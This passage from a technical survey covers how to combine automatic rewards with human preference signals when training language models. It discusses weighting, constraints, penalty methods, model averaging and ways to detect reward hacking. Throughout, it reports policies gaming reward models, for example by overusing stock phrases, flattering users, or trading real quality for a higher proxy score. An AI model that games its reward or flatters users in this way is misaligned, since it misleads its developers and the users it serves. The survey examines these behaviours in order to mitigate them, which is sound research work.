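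When the researchers trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell. The best combination of the two scores differed from the scores at the two separate peaks, because the rewards are correlated. They found this combination by fitting a surface to the quality scores from all these runs, and it gave better targets than the separate peaks.

With these targets, two constrained methods reached higher quality than a fixed-weight sum. The researchers chose the fixed weights after ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the targets, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The constrained method also held up better when they trained for three times as long. A fixed weight that works well for a short run can be wrong for a longer one, because the policy may pass one reward's proxy point before it reaches the other's.

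The targets have to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10%, quality improved faster at first but levelled off too low. When they raised them by 10%, the policy went past the point where the rewards were useful. Finding the targets takes evaluations at many points in several runs, which is a serious drawback if humans have to judge quality. The researchers also tested a method that searches for the targets during one longer run. It did well, but the range of possible targets was narrow, so its starting guesses may already have been good. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a more cautious procedure for a single reward model, which repeats the search several times and uses the most conservative result.

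Constraints don't remove the basic weakness of a sum. For a policy that can represent any distribution, the constrained optimum is proportional to π_ref·exp(Σ μ*ₖrₖ*). This is the weighted-sum optimum from earlier, with the learned weights in place of (1 − *w*)/β and *w*/β. In theory, the method finds good weights for a sum but doesn't reach any new policies, although Moskovitz and colleagues warn that training with those weights fixed from the start may not give the same result. The targets also apply to averages, so a policy can meet them with a mixture of very good and very bad answers.

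### Making extra reward worth less

If the reward for improving a score shrinks as the score rises, training favours raising the lower score. Wang and colleagues derive such a reward from the goal that the policy should produce what the reference model would if all its responses were good. A response's probability should then be proportional to π_ref(*y*)·P(good)^(1/β). Comparing this with the formula for the exact optimum shows that the reward has to be log P(good).

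Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(*r* − *r*_ref). If judgements of the different qualities are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good in every way is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

**R = Σ log σ(*rₖ* − *rₖ*,ref)**

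This sum behaves like a logical "and". In the two-response example, the probability of being good in both ways is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the second. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of the first response over the second by 1.8, while the plain sum leaves them unchanged. The transform also reduces the incentive for pushing scores very high. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely with raw scores, but only 1% more likely with transformed scores.

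The same reasoning suggests how to include a verifier. If 95% of the answers it accepts are correct, and 5% of those it rejects, a pass adds log 0.95 = −0.05 to the score and a fail adds log 0.05 = −3.00. Failing the check then lowers the score by 2.94 points relative to passing. If 30% of rejected answers are in fact correct, the difference is only 1.15. The verifier's influence depends on how often it is wrong, and a perfect verifier would rule out every answer it rejected. Wang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

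They tested the formula on helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models trained on crowdworkers' choices, and compared it with the best of several plain sums with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. At every distance from the reference model, the transformed rewards produced more responses that beat the starting model's typical response on both qualities. Because the improvement appeared even close to the reference model, where there is little reward hacking, the "and" effect probably accounts for much of it. In separate tests on one quality at a time, the transform also made the policy less likely to use shortcuts such as turning answers into lists or telling people to see a professional. Another reward model scored the combined results, so the experiment used human preferences in training but not in evaluation.

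In this method, the reference scores take the place of an explicit weight. If the developer lowers the reference for helpfulness, the helpfulness reward levels off sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. In their main training runs, Wang and colleagues set the harmlessness reference at the starting model's median score and the helpfulness reference at roughly its 75th percentile, and they say other choices might work better.

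Later results suggest that the log-sigmoid doesn't reliably prevent gaming. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several transforms on a single reward model, with another language model as judge. After one pass through the training data, the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons with the starting model. The log-sigmoid gave 47.6%, and an ordinary sigmoid, σ(*r* − *r*_ref), gave 70.8%. But when Fu and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each run, raw scores gave 70.5%, the log-sigmoid 72.2% and the sigmoid 69.4%. The sigmoid's main benefit was that the developer had more time to stop training before quality fell. These runs used PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. With GRPO, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking, and the sigmoid helped only slightly.

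An ordinary sigmoid might be a worse choice than a log-sigmoid for combining the signals. It can't fall below zero, so failing completely on one quality lowers the total by at most one point. A response with a 99% chance of being good in one way and a 1% chance in the other scores 1.00, while a response with 49% on both scores 0.98. With the log-sigmoid, the balanced response scores much higher than the lopsided one, because log 0.01 is −4.6.

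### Adding rules and penalties

A developer can also keep the sum and add terms that target particular faults. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, extract rules from preference data automatically. They showed 256 pairs of responses to DeepSeek-R1, had it reason about why one was better, and had it turn that reasoning into general rules, such as avoiding claims that the context doesn't support. After the model merged duplicates, only 1–2% of the rules were left. During training, a smaller language model checked each response against every rule, and the reward was

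reward-model score + 10·(share of rules satisfied) − 7.5 − KL penalty.

The 7.5 cancels out within each group, so the factor of 10 is the effective weight. A response that satisfies an additional 10% of the rules gains one point on the reward model's scale.

Wang and Xiong trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, using win rates corrected for length. The model won 21.6% of comparisons when trained with the rules, 15.1% with the reward model alone, and 16.8% with the reward model and settings tuned to control length. The win rate was 14.5% in a version without the factor of 10 or the instruction to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was concise, so the rules alone didn't produce the improvement. On prompts like those in training, the gain was small. The model trained with the rules won 77.2% of comparisons against the starting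 model, and the best alternative won 76.1%.

The rules may also have delayed reward hacking. In runs with two passes through the data, the win rate on familiar prompts began to fall after step 52 with the reward model alone, but stayed high with the rules. Tuning for length also prevented the fall on those prompts, but scored about 5 points lower than the rules on AlpacaEval 2. Each of these checks used only 128 prompts. The preferences behind the rules came from GPT-4, and language models judged the results, so the experiment is better evidence about the method than about human ratings.

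Rules written before training can't cover faults that appear only later. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October, introduce a method called Dynalize that writes penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and adds at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response, and the reward becomes

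reward-model score − 0.5·(number of penalties triggered).

The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it any more.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on mental health counselling, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences, and on creative writing, using one trained on readers' preferences. The table shows the average benchmark scores late in training and the best score at any point.

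| | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling benchmark (1–6), late | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counselling benchmark, best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Writing benchmark (0–100), late | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Writing benchmark, best | 58.9 | 62.1 |

In both tasks, the policy trained without penalties had the higher reward-model score and the lower benchmark score. About 60% of its counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". A single "Okay" opening is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect that most of the others begin the same way.

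Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs that showed the bad behaviours to its roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained it. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. The correction methods described earlier may carry the same risk, because fixing the faults that people have found may just lead the policy to exploit others.

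Dynalize's main drawback is that a language model has to check every response. It also can't penalise a habit until the policy has learned it, and a language model rather than a person decides what counts as a fault. Some of its penalties seem debatable, such as the one for repeatedly reassuring people that they don't have to do an exercise perfectly, which some psychologists might consider good practice. Language models also judged both benchmarks. The counselling judge was the same model that had proposed the penalties, but two other judges agreed that the policy trained with penalties was better. A developer who can collect only a few human ratings could have people review each new penalty, since there were only 20 in counselling and 15 in creative writing.

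### Averaging separately trained models

All of these methods fix the trade-off, or a rule for finding it, before or during training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, let the developer choose afterwards. They train one copy of a model on each reward and then average the copies' network weights, the numbers that determine what the model does:

θ = (1 − λ)·θ_P + λ·θ_H.

Here θ_P is the model trained on the automatic reward and θ_H is the one trained on the human signal. To choose λ, the developer generates outputs at several values and keeps the value that gives the best results. Comparing 11 mixtures this way takes two training runs, instead of the 11 needed to test 11 values of *w*.

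It may seem surprising that this works, since a neural network isn't linear. An idealised case helps to explain it. If averaging the network weights also averaged the log-probabilities of each output, apart from a constant, the mixed model would be proportional to π_P^(1−λ)·π_H^λ. Substituting the exact optimum for each reward gives

π_ref·exp(((1 − λ)P + λH)/β) / Z,

which is the optimum for a weighted sum with *w* = λ. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, a model trained on P alone gives the useful answer only 2% of the time, and one trained on H alone gives it 27% of the time. The ideal mixture at λ = 0.5 gives it 63% of the time, because each model rules out the other's favourite bad answer. Real networks follow this pattern only approximately, and the approximation is better when the two copies haven't moved far apart.

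Rame and colleagues compared the averaged models with models trained on weighted sums, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and pairs of reward models, one scoring how complete a summary was and the other how factual. They measured the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles, averaging gave 0.367 and weighted sums gave 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging gave 1.176 and weighted sums gave 1.186. The two methods also gave similar results for image captions, where both rewards were automatic overlap metrics.

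Averaging approximates a weighted sum, so a gain on one signal can still offset a loss on the other. It also requires both copies to start from the same pre-trained model, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. If the copy trained only on the metric has learned serious faults, as the summariser that wrote broken sentences did, some of them could remain after averaging. In a blended run, the human signal would have penalised those faults from the start.

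### When a plain sum is enough

Weighted sums are still common. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* finds that most work on aligning language models to several goals combines the rewards into a single number, sometimes after normalising each one separately. Some recent research keeps the sum and improves the choice of weights. Jiang and colleagues, for example, choose weights that spread the trade-offs more evenly along the Pareto front. The alternatives also need tuning, because the range in HERO, the targets in constrained training, the reference scores in the log-sigmoid and the size of the penalty in Dynalize all affect how much each signal counts.

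A weighted sum is enough when the two signals mostly agree about the outputs the policy can write, because the weight then matters little. It is also enough when the developer is willing to trade one goal for the other. For example, DeepSeek accepted slightly lower accuracy in R1 in return for reasoning in a single language, and a sum is a natural way to express that choice.

A weighted sum can act as a gate, ranking every answer the verifier accepts above every answer it rejects, if the human score has fixed limits. Suppose the verifier gives 0 or 1 and the human score runs from 0 to 1. An accepted answer then gets at least 1 − *w* and a rejected one at most *w*, so the gate works whenever *w* is below 0.5. If the human score has a range of *M* points, *w* has to be below 1/(1 + *M*). A reward model whose scores vary by 9 points would need a weight below 0.1. The developer can limit the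 scores first and keep the plain sum, but the ranking holds only if the trainer adds the signals before normalising them.

A weighted sum is riskier when the automatic reward is an overlap metric, because neither signal clearly separates right outputs from wrong ones, and a policy can often find outputs that score very well on one and badly on the other. Before adopting a more complex method, a developer can read the outputs with the highest totals and check whether any score very low on either signal. If some do, and no reasonable weight removes them without losing good outputs, the log-sigmoid is a simple next step because it needs only a reference score for each signal. Constrained training needs repeated measurements of quality, and Dynalize needs a second model to check every response.

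## How should the weight be chosen, changed during training and checked?

A developer who uses a weighted sum still has to choose *w*. Social networks and video sites have faced a similar problem for years, because their recommender systems rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, viewing time and other behaviour. Employees usually choose these weights using live tests, user surveys and their own judgement. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) works out the best weights in a simple model where two producers compete for one user's attention.

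### What makes a signal worth more weight

Milli and colleagues describe each signal by three properties:

- **Value-faithfulness** is how much stronger the signal is for an item the user really values than for one the user values less. Likes do better on this than clicks.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how much effort it takes a producer to inflate the signal without improving the item.
- **Noise** is the error in predicting the signal, which tends to be larger when there are few past examples to learn from.

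These properties often conflict. Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, because it had far more viewing data. YouTube instead moved from views towards likes and dislikes, because misleading titles were attracting views.

The weight on a signal that serves the user best is proportional to the signal's value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its errors, if the errors in different signals are independent. Suppose a better answer scores on average 0.1 higher than a worse one on an automatic metric, and 0.3 higher on a reward model's predicted rating. The metric's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward model learned from few ratings, so its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ratios are 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the metric and 0.3/0.09 = 3.3 for the reward model, so the reward model should get 3.3/13.3 = 0.25 of the total weight. Weighting by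 value-faithfulness alone would give it 0.75. The better answer gets the higher total 84% of the time when the reward model's weight is 0.25, compared with 78% when it is 0.75. If more ratings halved the reward model's errors, its best weight would rise to 0.57.

Strategy-robustness doesn't appear in this formula because, in the model, both producers put the same effort into gaming, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Gaming therefore doesn't harm the user, but it wastes the producers' effort, so they would prefer more weight on signals that are hard to game. Noise always hurts the user, but producers may benefit from very noisy predictions because gaming then hardly changes who wins.

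The cancellation probably doesn't carry over to training, because a gamed answer and an honest one can appear in the same group, and the gamed one then gets the larger advantage. A developer should therefore start with the weight from the formula and lower it for a signal that is easily gamed.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They set weights for six reactions using one month's data, then ranked the next month's most-viewed links. The formula's weights selected links with more user value, less misinformation and better-quality sources than either weights based on value-faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights at the time. The reactions came from real people, but the researchers defined value by how closely a reaction tracked the "love" reaction. They also ranked old links, so nobody could adapt to the new weights.

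### Comparing a few weights

A formula like this can narrow the range of weights to test, since testing every combination is usually impractical. After putting the signals on a common scale, the developer can then train a policy at each of a few weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The run at zero shows whether the human signal adds anything. Small weights are worth testing too, because most of the extra goodbyes in Meta's test had already appeared at a weight of 0.1 on hearts. If behaviour changes a lot between two neighbouring weights, the next run should use a weight between them.

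The developer should compare policies that are about equally far from the reference model. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.19 at *w* = 0.5 and 0.44 at *w* = 0.9, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of the weight with the effect of stronger optimisation. The developer can easily avoid this by saving checkpoints throughout each run and comparing those with similar KL divergences. These should be measured from the original model, because some training recipes change the reference model along the way. For instance, DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage.

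The best weight can change with the length of a run, so it helps to compare the policies at two lengths, including the one planned for the final model. Repeating at least one run with a different random seed shows how much results vary by chance.

The final comparison needs ratings that were not used to train the policy or the reward model. Raters should compare outputs on new prompts without knowing which policy produced each one. Ideally, they did not supply any of the training ratings and have enough time to check facts. Otherwise, if raters in both stages like flattery, a more flattering policy would look like an improvement.

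Choosing the winner also introduces a bias. If five weights are equally good and people compare each policy with a common opponent 780 times, the policy that scores best will on average appear about 2 percentage points better than it is. A second batch of ratings for the winner alone removes this bias.

### Letting the human signal fade

The weight can change during training. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) studied a case where people help at the start and the automatic reward then takes over. They used mountain car, a simulated task where a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The task reward was −1 for every time step until the car reached the top.

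Knox and Stone's earlier system, TAMER, learned to predict a human trainer's approval of each action. Policies that followed these predictions improved quickly, but policies that learned from the task reward often overtook them later. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the task reward as "poor yet flawless", which is flawless because it defines the goal. They tested eight ways of combining the two, using predictions learned from two real trainers, one typical and one the best of 19.

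Four of the methods beat the task reward alone, both over the whole run and at the end. In three of them, the weight on the human signal shrank by 2% after every episode, so it halved about every 34 episodes in a run of 500. None of the four worst methods used a shrinking weight. The methods also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking the weight.

In a follow-up, Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tried the four successful methods on mountain car again and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each method used the predicted approval differently:

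- Reward shaping added it to the task reward.
- Q augmentation added it to the estimated long-term value of each action, both when choosing actions and when learning.
- Action biasing added it to that estimate only when choosing actions.
- Control sharing let the human model choose the action some of the time.

Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks, even when the researchers varied the human weight widely. Reward shaping, the method closest to a blended reward, did worst, and on the pole task it made no significant difference even at its best weight. Knox and Stone explain this by arguing that changing the reward distorts what the policy learns about the task. They say that influencing only the policy's choice of actions leads it to try better ones, while it still learns their true value from the task reward.

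Knox and Stone also let the trainer give feedback at any time. The human model's influence rose in situations similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback, and fell elsewhere. All versions did better than the task reward alone, but each was run only three times, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was one of the researchers. The idea may still suit sparse ratings, because a reward model is probably more reliable on the kinds of prompt that people have rated recently.

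Another rule they mention, from work by Sridharan, gives the human signal more weight when the two signals agree more. This is reasonable if the task reward is right. But if the task reward is an overlap metric that the policy has learned to game, the two signals would disagree, and the human signal would lose weight just when the policy needed correcting.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, wrote that effective ways of combining the two kinds of reward were yet to be explored. A method from the previous year had extended the fading approach to deep neural networks. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained one network to predict long-term task reward, Q, and another to predict human feedback, H. The policy chose the action with the highest value of

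α_q·Q + α_h·H.

Both weights started at 1. The human weight, α_h, was multiplied by 0.9999 after every step, so it halved about every 6,900 steps and approached zero.

Arakawa and colleagues tested this in a small maze and a simulated taxi task, where a program simulated human feedback by approving moves towards the goal. They made the feedback late, irregular and limited to the early part of training. In the maze, adding delayed feedback to the task reward was no better than no feedback. DQN-TAMER learned faster and kept improving after the feedback stopped, while a policy that relied only on feedback stagnated. They also had a small robot car learn to get through a real maze from a person's facial expressions. It learned well although the software misread about 15% of them, but the demonstration had no comparison group.

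### Adding preferences late

Fading the human signal to zero only makes sense if the developer would be happy with a policy that maximised the automatic reward alone, because if training ran to the optimum, only the final weights would matter. In the earlier example with weak, good and gamed summaries, fading out the human signal at β = 0.05 would move the policy towards gaming 45% of its summaries.

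DeepSeek had the opposite problem with R1. Its rule-based checks were reliable on mathematics and code but couldn't measure how helpful a chat answer was, so the preference reward had to be active at the end of training. Because that reward was easy to game, DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 steps. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell.

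That plot alone doesn't show why performance fell. The policy may have learned to exploit the reward model, as DeepSeek believes, or training on chat may have made it lose some of its programming skill. A shorter preference phase would limit the damage in both cases. But 400 steps may not suit another model, because the right length depends on how quickly the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. R1 is also weak evidence about how long a policy can safely train on human ratings, because people didn't judge the 66,000 pairs of answers behind its helpfulness reward.

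At Google DeepMind, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) followed a similar order in *MusicRL*, with preferences from real users. They started from MusicLM, a model that turns text descriptions into music, and first trained it for 20,000 steps on two automatic scores, one for how well the music matched the text and one for sound quality. The quality score came from a model trained on people's ratings, so part of the "automatic" reward was indirectly human. The combination worked best with both scores on the same scale, so the researchers rescaled the quality score from 1–5 to 0–1.

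They then trained the resulting model for 1,000 more steps on a reward model of user preferences. Users of a public website heard two clips for each prompt and could give a trophy to the one they liked better, which yielded 300,000 comparisons. The reward model predicted 60% of the choices in a held-out set. This was probably close to the highest accuracy possible, because the researchers' own preferences matched the users' choices in 60% of the 156 pairs they checked.

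| Training | Result in listening tests, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only, 20,000 steps | Beat MusicLM in 83% of comparisons |
| User preferences only, 5,000 steps | Beat MusicLM in 74% |
| Automatic scores, then user preferences for 1,000 steps | Beat each of the other models in more than 62% |

This is some of the best public evidence on combining the two kinds of signal, because people both supplied the preferences and judged the results. The preference phase was less than 5% of the training steps, yet listeners noticed the difference. But comparing the three models doesn't show whether the order mattered. A single run on a weighted sum of all the scores, or one that used preferences first, might have done equally well.

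### Weights that adapt automatically

Some recent methods adjust the weights throughout training using statistics from the training run. *SAW* weights each reward by its relative spread, on the theory that a model has little left to learn from a reward that varies little. The developer can still multiply these weights by fixed priorities. In tests on calling software tools, with two rule-based rewards, the method raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and two training algorithms.

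This method is less suited to reward models because the ratio of standard deviation to mean depends on the zero point of the scale. Scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 have a ratio of 0.5. Adding 8 to every score lowers the ratio to 0.1 without changing which outputs the reward model prefers. *SAW* moves each scale so that its lowest possible score is close to zero, but a reward model may have no lowest score. The method can then use the lowest score in the batch, so one unusually bad output could change the weights.

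Lu and colleagues propose two other methods. One keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The number is larger when the latest checkpoint achieves a trade-off that no earlier one matched. This should have no effect with standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards cancels any factor that all the answers in the group share. So some of the improvements they report with GRPO may be due to chance.

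Their other method compares the rewards' gradients. If these are *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, it multiplies the weight of reward *i* by exp(*c*·*Iᵢ*), where *c* is a positive constant and

*Iᵢ* = *gᵢ*·(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + …),

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A reward gains weight if its own gradient is large and if improving it also improves the others. On the mathematics problems described earlier, this gave an average accuracy of 83.6% with answers of 650 tokens. The best of three fixed weightings had the same accuracy but used 831 tokens. During training, the weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, because the model learned it quickly, and the weight on accuracy kept growing. When the researchers tried two other models that could only shorten their answers by losing accuracy, the methods helped much less.

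The gradient method could be harmful when a policy is gaming a metric. Suppose the metric's gradient has length 2, and the human signal's gradient has length 1 and points in the opposite direction. Then *I* is 2·(2 − 1) = 2 for the metric and 1·(1 − 2) = −1 for the human signal, so the metric gains weight. The rule measures which reward is easiest to improve alongside the rest, but not whether the improvement is real. Neither *SAW* nor Lu and colleagues' main experiments used human ratings. Until someone tests these methods with such ratings, a developer could set a minimum weight for the human signal and use fresh ratings to check any large change.

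### Signs of gaming

Whatever the schedule, some signs of gaming are visible while training is still running:

| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| Measured reward rises while fresh ratings fall | Go back to the checkpoint with the best fresh ratings, then rate newer outputs and use them to correct the reward |
| The two signals agree less on new outputs | Have people rate the outputs where they disagree most, and correct or reduce the weight of whichever signal is wrong |
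| One phrase, format or length spreads | Ask people whether they like it, and penalise it if they don't |
| Results fall on a task outside the reward | Shorten that phase of training, or add the task to the reward |

Falling human ratings are the strongest evidence of a problem, but they are also the slowest and most expensive to collect. Measuring a drop in agreement between the two signals requires no new data, since both scores already exist for every output, but the drop can be a false alarm. Suppose a metric equals true quality plus an unrelated error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The metric's correlation with quality is then 0.71. If training makes the outputs more alike in quality and halves that standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the metric is as accurate as before. A drop in agreement is therefore a reason to collect ratings, and the weight should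 change only once people have identified which signal is wrong.

Counting phrases also takes little effort. A program could reliably detect the rise in goodbyes at Meta's moderate weight from about 1,300 messages per version, without any human ratings. It can compare how often every word, opening and format appears before and after training, so it doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases. People then need to judge only the few that have spread most, some of which will be harmless or even improvements.

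Averages can hide gaming that affects only some users or prompts. If a policy behaves badly towards only 2% of users, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with those users. Developers can look for such cases by checking vulnerable groups and sensitive topics separately. They also have to anticipate what could go wrong. For example, OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update without a test for flattery among its launch criteria.

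### How many ratings a check takes

Suppose people compare answers from two policies, and the developer wants to know whether the new policy's win rate *p* really differs from 50%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of comparisons needed is about

*n* = (1.96·0.5 + 0.84·√(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)².

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
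|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The loss of helpfulness at Meta's moderate weight was equivalent to a win rate of about 52% for the baseline, so detecting it reliably would have taken around 5,000 human comparisons. Even 780 comparisons is a lot when the outputs are difficult to judge. At the ten minutes per program that Wen and colleagues allowed, comparing 780 pairs of programs would take 260 hours.

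These numbers hold only if the comparisons are independent, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each person makes ten comparisons and any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, the number needed rises from 780 to about 1,130. Spreading the work over many people and prompts is therefore better than collecting many judgements from a few.

The number of comparisons required limits how many weights a developer can test. Testing four weights against a baseline at *w* = 0 takes 4 × 780 = 3,120 comparisons. Running four tests also increases the risk of at least one false alarm, and correcting for this raises the total to about 4,450. Comparing all five policies with one another would take over 13,000. With a budget of 2,000 comparisons, a developer can test only two weights against the baseline, and at only one distance from the reference model.

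When ratings are this scarce, it makes sense to start with weights that are far apart, because large differences take fewer ratings to detect. If several hundred comparisons then show no clear difference between two neighbouring weights, the choice between them probably matters little for average quality, and the developer can pick the one with fewer signs of gaming.

### When a model can judge instead

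A language model can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, which removes most of the random error but none of the bias. Suppose a model judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs. If its mistakes are random, a new policy's true win rate of 55% is measured as 53%, and a developer can still detect the difference with more comparisons. If all its mistakes favour the new policy, perhaps because that policy writes longer answers, the measured win rate could be 65% when people prefer the new policy only 45% of the time.

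Model judges are therefore most useful for narrowing the candidates. A developer can compare ten weights with a judge, discard the clearly bad ones and use the human ratings on the two or three that remain. A judge can also count how often a fault that people have already defined occurs, such as saying goodbye too early. The judge should not be the reward model used in training, or a model trained on the same labels, because it would probably make the mistakes the policy has learned to exploit. Meta's heart model, for example, overestimated the gains from training against it.

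For the final decision, the judge can supplement human ratings through the correction method described earlier, with people comparing a random sample of the pairs. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and win rates are near 50%, the correlation between them is 0.6. This reduces the number of human comparisons needed by 0.6², or 36%, from 780 to about 500.

Many judges will save less than that, because people often disagree with each other. A judge that agreed with people on 73% of comparisons, the rate at which researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other, would save only about a fifth of the human comparisons, leaving around 620. Before using the judge alone, a developer would need evidence that it ranks policies trained at different weights in the same order as people do. Gathering that evidence also takes human comparisons, and the developer would have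 to gather it again whenever the policy started to produce new kinds of output.
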